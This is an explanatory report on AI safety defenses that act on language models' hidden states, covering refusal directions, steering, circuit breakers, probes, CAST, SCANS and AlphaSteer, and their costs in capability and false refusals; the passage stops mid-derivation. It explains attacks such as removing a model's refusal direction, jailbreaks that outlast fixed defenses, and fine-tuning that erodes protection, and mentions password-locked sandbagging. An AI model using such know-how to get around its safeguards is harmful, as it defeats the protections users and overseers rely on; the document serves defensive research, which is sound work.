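# The capability and helpfulness costs of defenses that act on a model's hidden states

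## What defenses on hidden states do and what they can cost

Companies train large language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Some users get past that training with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make the model answer anyway. Many of the safeguards that companies add to this training work on text, for example by checking what the user typed or what the model wrote. Other defenses act on the model's hidden states, or activations, which are the numbers it computes between prompt and answer.

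Developers of defenses that act on hidden states often report that the model stays almost as useful as before. Others who test these defenses find wrong answers, refusals of harmless requests, extra computation, and protection that fails once an attacker adapts to it. What the defenses do to a hidden state helps explain how both groups can be reporting honestly.

### Hidden states and the refusal direction

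A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network processes each token's list separately. Each layer adds its results to the numbers already in the list, and this running total is called the residual stream. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the total at that point. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token, picks one and repeats the process.

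All layers read from the same total and add to it, so a change at one layer reaches all later layers, whatever they compute.

A list of numbers is also a point in space, so one can speak of directions. Much research on model internals assumes that models represent concepts as directions, an idea that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call the linear representation hypothesis. For refusal, the origin of the idea in its current form is the work of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the hidden states just after the end of each instruction, averaged each group and subtracted:

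r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This is the difference in means, and it yields one candidate direction for every layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a small validation set and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behavior least. In 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

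*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses this recipe, but it sorts prompts by whether the model refused them, whereas Arditi and colleagues sorted them by whether the request was harmful. The two criteria sort borderline prompts differently, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger. There may also be more than one refusal direction, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

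### Three ways to edit a hidden state

Steering means changing hidden states while the model runs. Write h for a hidden state and d for a direction of length 1.

Addition moves the hidden state along the direction: h' = h + αd, where α is the dose. With the refusal direction, a positive dose pushes toward refusal and a negative one away from it. Papers use different units for the dose, so the values cannot be compared directly across papers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* first scales the direction to length 1, as this report does. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses the unscaled difference in means, so a dose of 1 covers the whole distance between the harmful and harmless averages.

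Removal deletes the part of the hidden state h that lies along the direction d: h' = h − (h·d)d, where h·d is how far h extends in that direction. Anyone who has the model's weights can attack the model by removing its refusal direction. A defender can use the same formula to remove a direction that represents something unwanted.

Clamping requires a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands and then rebuilds the hidden state from them. Each feature has its own direction and a level of activity on each token. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Clamping a feature fixes its activity at a chosen value c, regardless of the prompt. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*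 (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) clamps a feature that drives refusal and adds back the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Clamping then amounts to adding the feature's direction w to the hidden state h, in the amount needed to move the feature's activity from its original value z to c, which gives h' = h + (c − z)w.

A toy model with two numbers per hidden state shows how these edits affect everything else. Let h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8).

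- Addition with α = 5 gives (3, 1) + (3, 4) = (6, 5).
- For removal, h·d = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.44, −1.08).
- Clamping a feature with direction d from activity 1 to activity 5 is a dose of 4 and gives (5.4, 4.2).

Suppose another ability, such as arithmetic, depends on the first coordinate, which was 3 before any edit. Addition changes it to 6, removal to 1.44, and clamping to 5.4, so all three edits affect arithmetic even though none was meant to.

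An ability that reads the hidden state along a perpendicular direction is less affected. Along (0.8, −0.6), the reading is 1.8 before the edits and after each one. In general, addition shifts a reading along a direction w by α(w·d), so the damage grows with α and with the overlap between w and d. The overlap in a real model has to be measured, but zero would be surprising. Templeton and colleagues also hypothesize that models hold more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. Addition can also weaken perpendicular readings, because most current models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each layer reads it. In the toy example, addition stretches h from a length of 3.2 to 7.8, so after rescaling the perpendicular reading shrinks to about 40 percent of what it was.

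Going by the formulas, defenders also seem to be limited to addition, the less precise method, or to clamping, which is closely related, because making a model refuse more requires one of them. Addition changes every prompt's hidden states by the full amount. Removal subtracts only as much of the direction as is already there, so it has little effect on prompts whose hidden states contain little of it. Arditi and colleagues found removal more precise than addition, measured by how well the edited models still predicted text.

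### Three families of defense

**Edits at run time** apply one of these operations during use, without changing the model's weights. The simplest version adds the same vector at the same strength on every request. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists refinements: taking vectors from a better-aligned model, setting the strength separately for each request, and keeping hidden states within a region estimated to be safe.

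**Gates** test a model's hidden states, without changing them, to decide whether a defense acts on a given request. The test is usually a probe, a small classifier that turns hidden states into a score, for example for harmfulness. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does something other than continue with the answer if the score passes a threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use probes together with separate classifier models that judge the conversation as text. When a gate doesn't trigger, the user gets exactly the answer the undefended model would have given, so a gate can lower the quality of answers only through false alarms. Some designs combine gates with steering and edit the hidden states only when the gate triggers.

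**Rerouting**, the method behind circuit breakers, retrains a model so that its hidden states on harmful answers move away from their original values while those on harmless text stay put. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). The defense is trained into the weights, so it adds no step to inference, the ordinary running of the model. Nothing inspects the request or edits a hidden state. *CounterSteer* (2026), which sorts defenses by where they intervene, accordingly puts circuit breakers with the training-time methods. When the retrained model runs, it computes different hidden states on harmful text, and a harmful answer becomes incoherent. The hidden states can change before the model has written anything. When the researchers gave a retrained Llama 3 model the opening of a harmful answer, its hidden states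 changed sharply while it was still processing that opening.

### What a defense can cost

Most obviously, a defended model may get ordinary tasks wrong that it used to get right. Benign utility is the defended model's score as a share of its undefended score, so a model that drops from 80 to 76 percent on a test has kept 95 percent of its benign utility.

False refusals, or over-refusals, are refusals of harmless requests. They can be hard to count. Researchers often search answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a rerouted model may produce garbled text instead of a polite refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore also used a perplexity score, which measures how improbable a text is.

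Defenses can also add computation and delay. Adding a vector takes little computation, and so does running a small probe, since the model has already computed the hidden states that the probe reads. Using a second language model to check every exchange takes much more. A gate that checks only the request can act at the end of prefill, the stage in which the model processes its input before it writes the first token, but a gate that checks the answer has to keep running while the model writes.

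Among the side effects of these defenses, standard tests are most likely to miss changes in unrelated behavior. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) use the term "entanglement" for cases where an intervention aimed at one safety behavior shifts others, such as flattery of the user, social bias, moral judgment or political leaning. They measure it as the root mean square of the score changes on all the datasets the intervention did not target. Squaring keeps gains and losses from canceling out, so a model that becomes less biased but flatters users more still counts as changed.

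Six benchmarks carry most of the evidence on costs and protection.

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects |
| GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic, with grade-school word problems |
| XSTest | False refusals of safe prompts that sound unsafe ("How can I kill a Python process?"), alongside truly unsafe ones |
| OR-Bench | False refusals again, on a much larger, machine-generated set of prompts that look harmful and are not |
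| WildChat | Refusals in ordinary use, with real conversations between people and ChatGPT |
| HarmBench | Protection: how often a range of attacks gets the model to carry out harmful requests |

XSTest and OR-Bench consist of prompts chosen to provoke mistakes, and WildChat does not, so refusal rates on the first two can't be compared directly with rates on WildChat. The three undefended models tested in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) had an average false refusal rate of 20.5 percent on XSTest. Zou and colleagues tested two other undefended models, which refused 2.0 and 2.2 percent of a sample of 500 harmless WildChat requests. Studies also differ in when they use WildChat. Zou and colleagues train a defense first and then measure how often the defended model refuses harmless WildChat requests. Cunningham and colleagues start by setting a classifier's threshold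 so that it flags 0.1 percent of WildChat, then measure how much protection it provides at that threshold.

### Static and adaptive attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output or action. It means little unless the reader knows what the attacker knew. A static attack is fixed in advance, such as a stored collection of jailbreak prompts. An adaptive attack is designed against the defense being tested, by someone who can see whether the defense holds and try again.

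How much *access* an attacker has is separate from whether the attack is tuned to the defense. Some attackers can only type into a chat window, while others hold the weights and can compute on the model's internals. O'Brien and colleagues optimized attack strings on the internals of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini with steering switched off, then tried the strings on the steered model. This attack used deep access to the model but was still static, because nobody had tuned it against the steering. Zou and colleagues similarly caution that the attackers in their comparison did not know the probes existed and did not optimize against them.

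A defense can score very well on a static set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. *CounterSteer* makes this point about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. It cites a public challenge that collected 461,000 attacks to show that fixed defenses become less effective when attackers optimize against them.

### Four views of the cost

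Zou and colleagues argue that circuit breakers give strong protection, even against attacks not seen in training, with almost no loss of capability.

A second camp accepts that steering every request does harm, and attributes the harm to applying it indiscriminately. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee et al., 2024) proposed a gate that turns steering on only for requests that need it.

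Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic and Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for using a probe to read hidden states without changing them. Both groups would back up the probe with a language model that examines doubtful requests more closely.

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and Microsoft, argue that editing hidden states itself causes the problem, because the features that drive refusal appear to be entangled with general abilities. Siu and colleagues argue that such editing also causes problems in the model's behavior.

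## The case that circuit breakers protect at almost no cost

In 2024 it was widely accepted that making a model harder to attack also makes it worse at ordinary tasks. The usual example was adversarial training, which trains a model on known attacks. According to Zou and colleagues, it reduces capability roughly in proportion to the protection it adds, and it often fails against attacks that were not in the training data. They also criticized input and output filters, which use a lot of computation and which skilled attackers can still get past. They presented circuit breakers as a way to avoid the trade-off.

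### Why diverting hidden states should stop unknown attacks

Refusal training teaches a model to enter a refusing state when it sees a harmful request. But the hidden states that produce harmful answers remain, and a jailbreak that gets around the refusal can reach them.

Zou and colleagues therefore start from the output. Countless prompts can get a model to explain how to build a bomb, but on their account the model always computes the explanation through hidden states that represent harmful content. If training diverts those hidden states, the defender doesn't have to foresee the attacker's prompt. The defender needs only a good sample of harmful answers, which are much easier to list than all the prompts that might produce them.

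Longer answers also help the defender, because the attacker has to keep the model complying with the harmful request at every token, and the defense can work at any of them.

This argument assumes that a harmful answer passes through much the same hidden states whichever attack produced it. The paper states this as fact, but its examples only partly support it. When a rerouted Mistral model was given the opening of a drug recipe, its hidden states changed before it had written anything, as Llama-3's did. When the researchers disguised the drug's name, the hidden states changed clearly only after the model had started writing. The answer still turned into nonsense, so the later tokens did provide the extra chance that the argument predicts, but the wording of the prompt evidently affects when the defense starts to work.

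### How representation rerouting works

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains examples of what the model should become unable to write. Zou and colleagues used an uncensored language model to generate short harmful requests with answers, then removed any that closely resembled the HarmBench requests they planned to test on. The retain set, which contains examples of behavior the model should keep, combines ordinary instructional conversations from the UltraChat collection with prompts from XSTest, so a good XSTest score for the released model partly reflects prompts it saw in training.

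The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. In the copy they train, they leave the weights alone and add LoRA adapters, small matrices whose output corrects the output of the frozen weights. Each training step then goes like this:

1. Run a batch from each set through both copies and record the hidden states.
2. On the harmful text, compute the rerouting loss, ReLU(cos(original, new)).
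3. On the harmless text, compute the retain loss, ‖original − new‖₂, which is the ordinary distance between the two hidden states.
4. Multiply each loss by its current weight, add them, and adjust the adapters to make the sum smaller.

The cosine measures how closely the directions of two hidden states match, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular to −1 for opposite. ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Suppose the original model computes (3, 1) for some harmful text, as in the earlier example. If the new model computes (6, 2), the direction is unchanged and the loss is 1, its maximum. A hidden state of (1, 2) gives a loss of about 0.71, and (1, −3), which is perpendicular, gives 0. The opposite state (−3, −1) also gives 0, so pushing the hidden state past perpendicular does not reduce the loss further.

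A perpendicular hidden state can still carry some of the old information. If the state changes from (3, 1) to (1, −3), the first coordinate drops from 3 to 1, so a later layer that reads only that coordinate still gets a third of the original signal. The loss changes the direction of the hidden state as a whole, but it may not erase everything the state represents. Whether this disrupts a harmful answer has to be tested.

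The retain loss is stricter because it penalizes any change in direction or length. Moving a harmless hidden state from (3, 1) to (3.3, 1.4) gives a loss of 0.5.

The weights of the two losses change during training. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150, so the rerouting weight falls from about 10 to 5 while the retain weight rises from about 0 to 5. In effect, the training first disrupts harmful processing and then increasingly repairs whatever else it disturbed.

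For both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, to the request as well as the answer, and put adapters in layers 0 through 20. Training took 20 minutes on one A100 data-center graphics processor.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* also tested other ways of diverting hidden states, including RMU, an older method for making models unlearn dangerous knowledge. RMU pushes harmful hidden states toward a fixed random direction. On Llama-3, the training failed to converge. On Mistral, RMU protected better than rerouting, with an average attack success rate of 2.8 percent against 7.0. But Mistral scored 7.1 with RMU and 7.5 with rerouting on MT-Bench, which grades answers to open-ended questions on a ten-point scale. The paper's own results therefore show the old trade-off between protection and capability, and it favors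 the cosine loss used in rerouting because that gave the best balance.

### Why the retain set includes refusals

Zou and colleagues added examples of refusals to Llama-3's retain set because Llama-3, unlike Mistral, had already learned to refuse. Rerouting could damage those refusals, since they also occur in conversations about harmful things.

They then trained a version without the refusal examples. Leaving them out made the model safer but less useful. Average attack success over six attacks fell from 2.5 to 0.6 percent, and the MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.7. The undefended model scored 8.05, so the loss was about seven times as large as in the final version. The paper doesn't explain the lower MT-Bench score. One possibility is that the rerouting spreads further into ordinary conversation without the refusal examples.

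The existing refusals also caused a problem in the circuit breaker set, because a model that refuses well may not enter harmful states when given a harmful request. The researchers therefore deleted the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful answers. This cut average attack success from 5.8 to 2.5 percent and lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 8.0.

The finding that circuit breakers protect a model with almost no loss of capability or helpfulness applies to one carefully chosen version. Other versions in the same paper give more protection but cause a greater loss.

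### What the 2024 tests found

The main results cover nine attacks and one setting with plain harmful requests. The Open LLM score is the average of six benchmarks, three of which are also reported separately here.

| | Llama-3-8B | with rerouting | Mistral-7B | with rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success (%) | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
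| Open LLM average (%) | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| MMLU (%) | 65.6 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| GSM8K (%) | 78.6 | 78.5 | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 78.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 82.6 |

About two thirds of the undefended Llama-3's average attack success rate comes from three attacks that need more than chat access. Attackers who could write the start of the model's answer succeeded 84.9 percent of the time before rerouting and 3.3 percent after. The rate fell from 80.4 to 9.6 percent for attackers who could optimize the numbers fed into the first layer, and from 91.2 to 8.7 percent for those who could edit hidden states. The drop was smaller for PAIR, an attack that needs only chat access and uses another language model to refine the prompts. It succeeded 18.7 percent of the time before rerouting and 7.5 percent after. The PAIR result is closer to the relevant comparison for a company that keeps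 its weights private.

Zou and colleagues report a capability loss of under 1 percent. That is right for MT-Bench and the Open LLM average, but scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, fell by more than 2 percent on both models. They report no error bars, but HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so a drop of around two points is unlikely to be noise. The loss is still small, and arithmetic scores, where one might fear damage most, barely changed.

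For comparison, they used R2D2, an adversarially trained version of Mistral from the HarmBench project, which three of them had worked on. It scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench and had an average attack success rate of 31.7 percent, though it beat rerouting on GCG, the attack it was trained against. R2D2 had different chat training from the standard Mistral model, so its low MT-Bench score can't be attributed entirely to the defense.

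The method also worked on a model that takes images. Zou and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and tested the model on 133 harmful requests with pictures. Compliance fell from 77.4 to 2.3 percent without an attack, and from 91.0 to 14.3 percent when attackers with full access to the model altered the pictures. Putting an instruction to refuse harmful requests before each request to the undefended model did not reduce compliance when the pictures were altered. The defended model's scores on two tests of ordinary image tasks stayed within half a point of the original's.

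"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" tested AI agents on 100 requests for harmful function calls, such as sending a fraudulent email. Llama-3 complied with 58 of them before circuit-breaker training and 8 after. When the attacker could force the model to begin its response with a function call, it complied with 82 before training and 14 after. The model's score on a standard test of function calling rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

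These results support the claim about unforeseen attacks, but protection against unforeseen harms depends on which harms the model was trained on. The researchers also trained separate versions of Llama-3 on one category of harm each and attacked them in all six categories. The version trained on cybercrime had an attack success rate of 4.4 percent for cybercrime and 80.1 percent for misinformation. The version trained on chemical and biological harms had a rate of 1.6 percent in its own category and 59.0 percent for cybercrime. Training on a broad category, such as general harmful content, carried over much better. The defender doesn't have to predict every attack but still has to decide in advance what the model should never write.

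### Rerouting against probes

If harmful answers leave traces in the hidden states, a defender could detect those traces without changing the model. Zou and colleagues tested this option with two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, trained on the same harmful and harmless text. The probes read one layer, the 16th in Mistral and the last in Llama-3, and scored every token of the answer. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped and gave a refusal message.

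To make the comparison fair, the researchers set the threshold so that the probes refused about as many harmless WildChat requests as the rerouted model did. Then they ran four attacks and a set of plain harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

| Defense | Llama-3: harmless requests refused | Llama-3: attack success | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Mistral: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
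| None | 2.2 | 32.6 | 2.0 | 80.6 |
| Linear probe | 6.2 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 19.0 |
| Neural-network probe | 6.2 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 14.3 |
| Rerouting | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 11.2 |

Rerouting outperformed the probes on average for both models, though only narrowly against the better probe on Mistral. Its test was also harder, because the attackers were unaware of the probes, while any attack that computes on the model's internals automatically accounts for rerouting, which is part of the weights. However, the probes were simple and read only a single layer, and the authors left better ones to future work.

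The refusal figures have had less attention than the attack results. On Llama-3, refusals rose from 11 to 31 out of 500 prompts, too large an increase to plausibly be due to chance. On Mistral they rose from 10 to 17, which could be due to chance. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims protection "without sacrificing utility". Scores on MT-Bench and the Open LLM benchmarks would hardly reflect such a change, because few of their questions resemble requests a model should refuse.

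Zou and colleagues acknowledge the rise in refusals but consider it modest. They report that the adversarially trained Mistral refused 10.6 percent of the same requests and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6 percent.

They searched every model's answers for refusal phrases but used the perplexity score, which catches garbled answers, only on rerouted models (Appendix B). The extra check could only raise the count for rerouted models, but without it they would have missed the failures most typical of rerouting. Undefended models rarely produce garbled text, so the mismatch probably makes little difference. A bigger gap is that neither check would detect an answer that is fluent but worse than before.

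The percentages also don't measure how bad each refusal is for the user. A harmless request that trips a probe gets a refusal message, while one that triggers rerouting may get gibberish. The authors suggest adding a probe that detects when rerouting has taken effect, stops the answer and displays an explanation.

### Later tests by other researchers

Others have since found similarly small losses of capability. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) compared circuit breakers with their own defense on six model families. They used the released circuit-breaker model for Llama-3 and trained new ones for Yi-1.5, Qwen3, Gemma-2, Mistral and GLM-4. Circuit breakers lowered MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points (on Mistral) and MT-Bench scores by at most 0.16 (on Llama-3). Yi-1.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-2 lost nothing on either test.

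Protection varied much more. Muhamed and colleagues attacked each model by removing its refusal direction, which requires access to the weights. The attack succeeded 1.1 percent of the time on the rerouted Llama-3 and never on the rerouted Yi-1.5. On Qwen3 it succeeded 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 90.7 percent without the defense, and on Gemma-2 65.0 percent, compared with 66.5. Circuit breakers therefore didn't degrade Gemma-2, but they barely protected it against this attack. And although the attack never succeeded on the rerouted Yi-1.5, that model complied with 50.3 percent of plain harmful requests, up from 27.0 percent before rerouting. Muhamed and colleagues tried only three to five training settings per model, and more tuning might have helped. Still, measuring how much a defense degrades a model is of little use without also measuring how well it protects that same model.

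O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used circuit breaking to keep models from using biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for some, and compared filtering with circuit breaking. Both had only minor effects on general ability. The methods also complemented each other. A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt supplied the relevant text, and adding circuit breaking largely prevented that.

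But circuit breaking wore off quickly when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, though they weren't trying to break the defense. A company that adapts a rerouted model to its own documents could weaken the protection by accident, so it would have to test the model again and perhaps repeat the rerouting.

Rerouting can wear off partly because the blocked ability is still there. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) rerouted models that show a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password. With the password, the rerouted models' accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original.

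*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) generalizes the circuit breaker loss by adding a term that compares the new hidden states on harmful text with those on harmless text. Later attacks designed to beat circuit breakers succeeded far more often than those in the original paper, which is part of the motivation for such work.

### Cygnet

Nine of the ten people who wrote the circuit breakers paper listed an affiliation with Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. The paper reports results for Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling hidden states. Cygnet scored higher than the original model on MT-Bench (8.21 against 8.05) and on the Open LLM average (71.9 against 68.8). Attacks on it succeeded 0.8 percent of the time on average, and the only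 attack that succeeded at all was the one that optimizes the numbers fed into the first layer.

The gains may come from Cygnet's additional training rather than its protection, since rerouting alone slightly lowered both scores. Cygnet shows that a well-protected model can also be capable, but the paper doesn't test a version without circuit breakers, so we can't tell how much they reduce its capability.

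Gray Swan turned Cygnet into a product, with a free chat page, paid access for developers and a service that screens text for harmful content. In its announcement, *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet*, the company promises performance that matches or exceeds that of leading models of the same size, and says it plans to extend the approach to both large and small models. It also acknowledges that no existing model, including Cygnet, can guarantee absolute safety.

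By spring 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* page no longer listed Cygnet among the company's products. It listed Shade, a tool for testing AI systems, along with public attack competitions and private expert testing. The company still promotes the research, and its *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* calls circuit breakers "the first adversarially robust alignment technique", but its business has moved toward testing other companies' models and protecting them while they run. Cygnet's disappearance from the list is weak evidence about whether the method works, because an eight-billion-parameter model built in 2024 would have been out of date by then anyway.

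## The case for steering only where it is needed

Adding a refusal vector requires no training run, unlike circuit breakers, and can stop nearly every jailbreak in static tests. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied one to every request on three open models of seven to nine billion parameters, and each model then refused more than 99 percent of jailbreak prompts. But the models also became nearly useless. The share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B fully answered fell from 92.4 percent to 4 percent, and Gemma-2-9B's score on GSM8K fell from 79 percent to zero.

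Supporters of selective steering attribute this damage to applying steering to requests that didn't need it. O'Brien and colleagues, who saw losses with always-on feature steering, attribute them to the edit itself. Under either explanation, leaving harmless requests unedited avoids harming the responses to them. The difficulty is identifying those requests from the hidden states, usually before the model has written anything.

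### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a gate in front of ordinary addition. Their method, CAST, uses a refusal vector v and a condition vector c, which represents a class of prompts such as harmful ones:

h' = h + f(s)αv, where f(s) = 1 if s > θ and 0 otherwise

The score s is the cosine between the hidden state h and its own projection onto c. It equals |h·c| / (‖h‖‖c‖), which measures how closely h lines up with c, ignoring the sign. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the projection. In the toy model from earlier, with h = (3, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2.6 / 3.16, or about 0.82. The request therefore gets full-strength steering if the threshold θ is 0.5 and none if θ is 0.9.

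The check happens once, while the model processes the prompt. If the gate triggers, the model adds v at every later step of the answer.

To make the condition vector, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired them with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and took the direction along which the hidden states varied most. They then searched for the combination of layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. Harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones at some layers, so the search also covered whether the gate should trigger above or below the threshold.

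They tested seven models on 450 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage refused.

| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: always on | Harmful: gated | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: always on | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
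| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

On average, always-on steering raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.8 to 85.4 percent, while gated steering raised them only to 3.6 percent. The gated models also refused fewer harmful requests, 84.0 percent compared with 93.0 percent for the always-on models. Zephyr had the worst result with the gate, going from 1 refusal in 500 harmless prompts to 34.

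This is strong evidence that a gate can work on familiar prompts, but the test was easy in some respects. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, like the harmless prompts used to build the gate, and the harmful ones came from the benchmark on which the researchers had modeled their generated prompts. They ran no jailbreaks and no standard capability tests. They also counted any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "harm" as a refusal, so an answer that explained a crime and added that it was illegal would have counted as safe.

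Lee and colleagues warn that their method is highly sensitive to its settings. Good thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 on Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 on Zephyr, so a defender has to search again for every model. The gate also depends on how distinct the target category is. Limiting a model to one topic and having it refuse the rest worked better for hate speech than for legal questions, which are closer to other everyday requests.

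### SCANS

Cao, Yang and Zhao (2025), in *SCANS*, set out to fix models that already refuse too much. Llama 2 7B refused 58 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest. Their method therefore steers harmful requests toward refusal and harmless ones away from it:

h' = h + σαr, where σ = −1 if s < θ and +1 otherwise

Here r is the difference between the mean hidden states for 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions, and it is added in roughly the middle third of the layers. To compute the score s, the researchers append an agreeable word such as "Sure" to the request and subtract the hidden state after that word from the hidden state at the end of the request. They reason that agreeing to something harmful shifts the hidden state in a characteristic way. The score is the cosine between this shift for a new request and the average shift for known harmful requests, averaged over several layers.

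With SCANS, Llama 2 7B's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 58.0 to 9.2 percent, while its refusals of unsafe ones fell only from 100 to 93.5 percent. Across the four models tested, false refusals fell by an average of 24.7 percentage points on XSTest and 26.3 on OKTest, a similar benchmark. Cao and colleagues compared SCANS with undefended models and with other ways of reducing false refusals, but not with always-on refusal steering.

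SCANS selects the direction of the edit, but σ is never zero, so it edits the hidden states of every request, including harmless ones. The capability results show a loss.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU with SCANS | Perplexity on WikiText-2 before | Perplexity with SCANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.2 | 40.5 | 7.76 | 9.32 |
| Vicuna 7B | 49.9 | 46.8 | 7.34 | 11.53 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.6 | 53.0 | 6.86 | 7.29 |
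| Vicuna 13B | 55.8 | 55.0 | 6.37 | 7.07 |

Cao and colleagues describe the 7B models' MMLU loss as within 5 percent. That fits the two models' average loss in percentage points, but Llama 2 7B lost 6.7 points, a seventh of its score. The paper doesn't separate the loss caused by the edit itself from the loss caused by questions that the harmfulness test misclassified as harmful. The 13B models lost less than a point, so editing every request doesn't always lower MMLU scores much.

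Here too, small changes to the threshold have large effects. On Llama 2 7B, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 9.2 to 33.2 percent, while raising it to 0.80 cut refusals of unsafe ones from 93.5 to 71 percent. The researchers cite these results as their reason for choosing 0.75, so they tuned the threshold on benchmarks that they also used to report success.

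### AlphaSteer and the null space

A gate with a threshold gives a request either nothing or the full dose, so one mistake can cost the whole answer. Sheng and colleagues use no threshold. They learn a matrix Δ that computes a separate edit for each hidden state:

h' = h + αΔh

Ideally, Δh is zero when h comes from a harmless request and equals the refusal vector r when h comes from a harmful one.

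The hidden states of many harmless prompts form the columns of a matrix H. The requirement for harmless requests is then ΔH = 0, so every row of Δ must be perpendicular to every sampled harmless state. The vectors that satisfy this form the left null space of H.

Δ stays inside the null space if it has the form Δ = WP, where P is a projection that removes every component lying along the sampled harmless states H, so PH = 0. Then ΔH = WPH = 0 for any W, so W can be chosen to meet the other requirement.

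Finding P from H directly is slow when there are thousands of prompts. Sheng and colleagues instead use HHᵀ, a square matrix whose size depends only on the length of a hidden state. It has the same null space. If xᵀHHᵀ = 0, then ‖Hᵀx‖² = xᵀHHᵀx = 0, so xᵀH = 0. Conversely, if xᵀH = 0, then xᵀHHᵀ = 0. The eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero span the null space. If U is the matrix with those eigenvectors as its columns, the projection is P = UUᵀ.

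Next come the harmful requests. Let M hold the hidden states of harmful prompts, and let R hold a copy of r for each of them. W should make WPM as close as possible to R without becoming too large, so the researchers minimize

‖WPM − R‖² + β‖WP‖²

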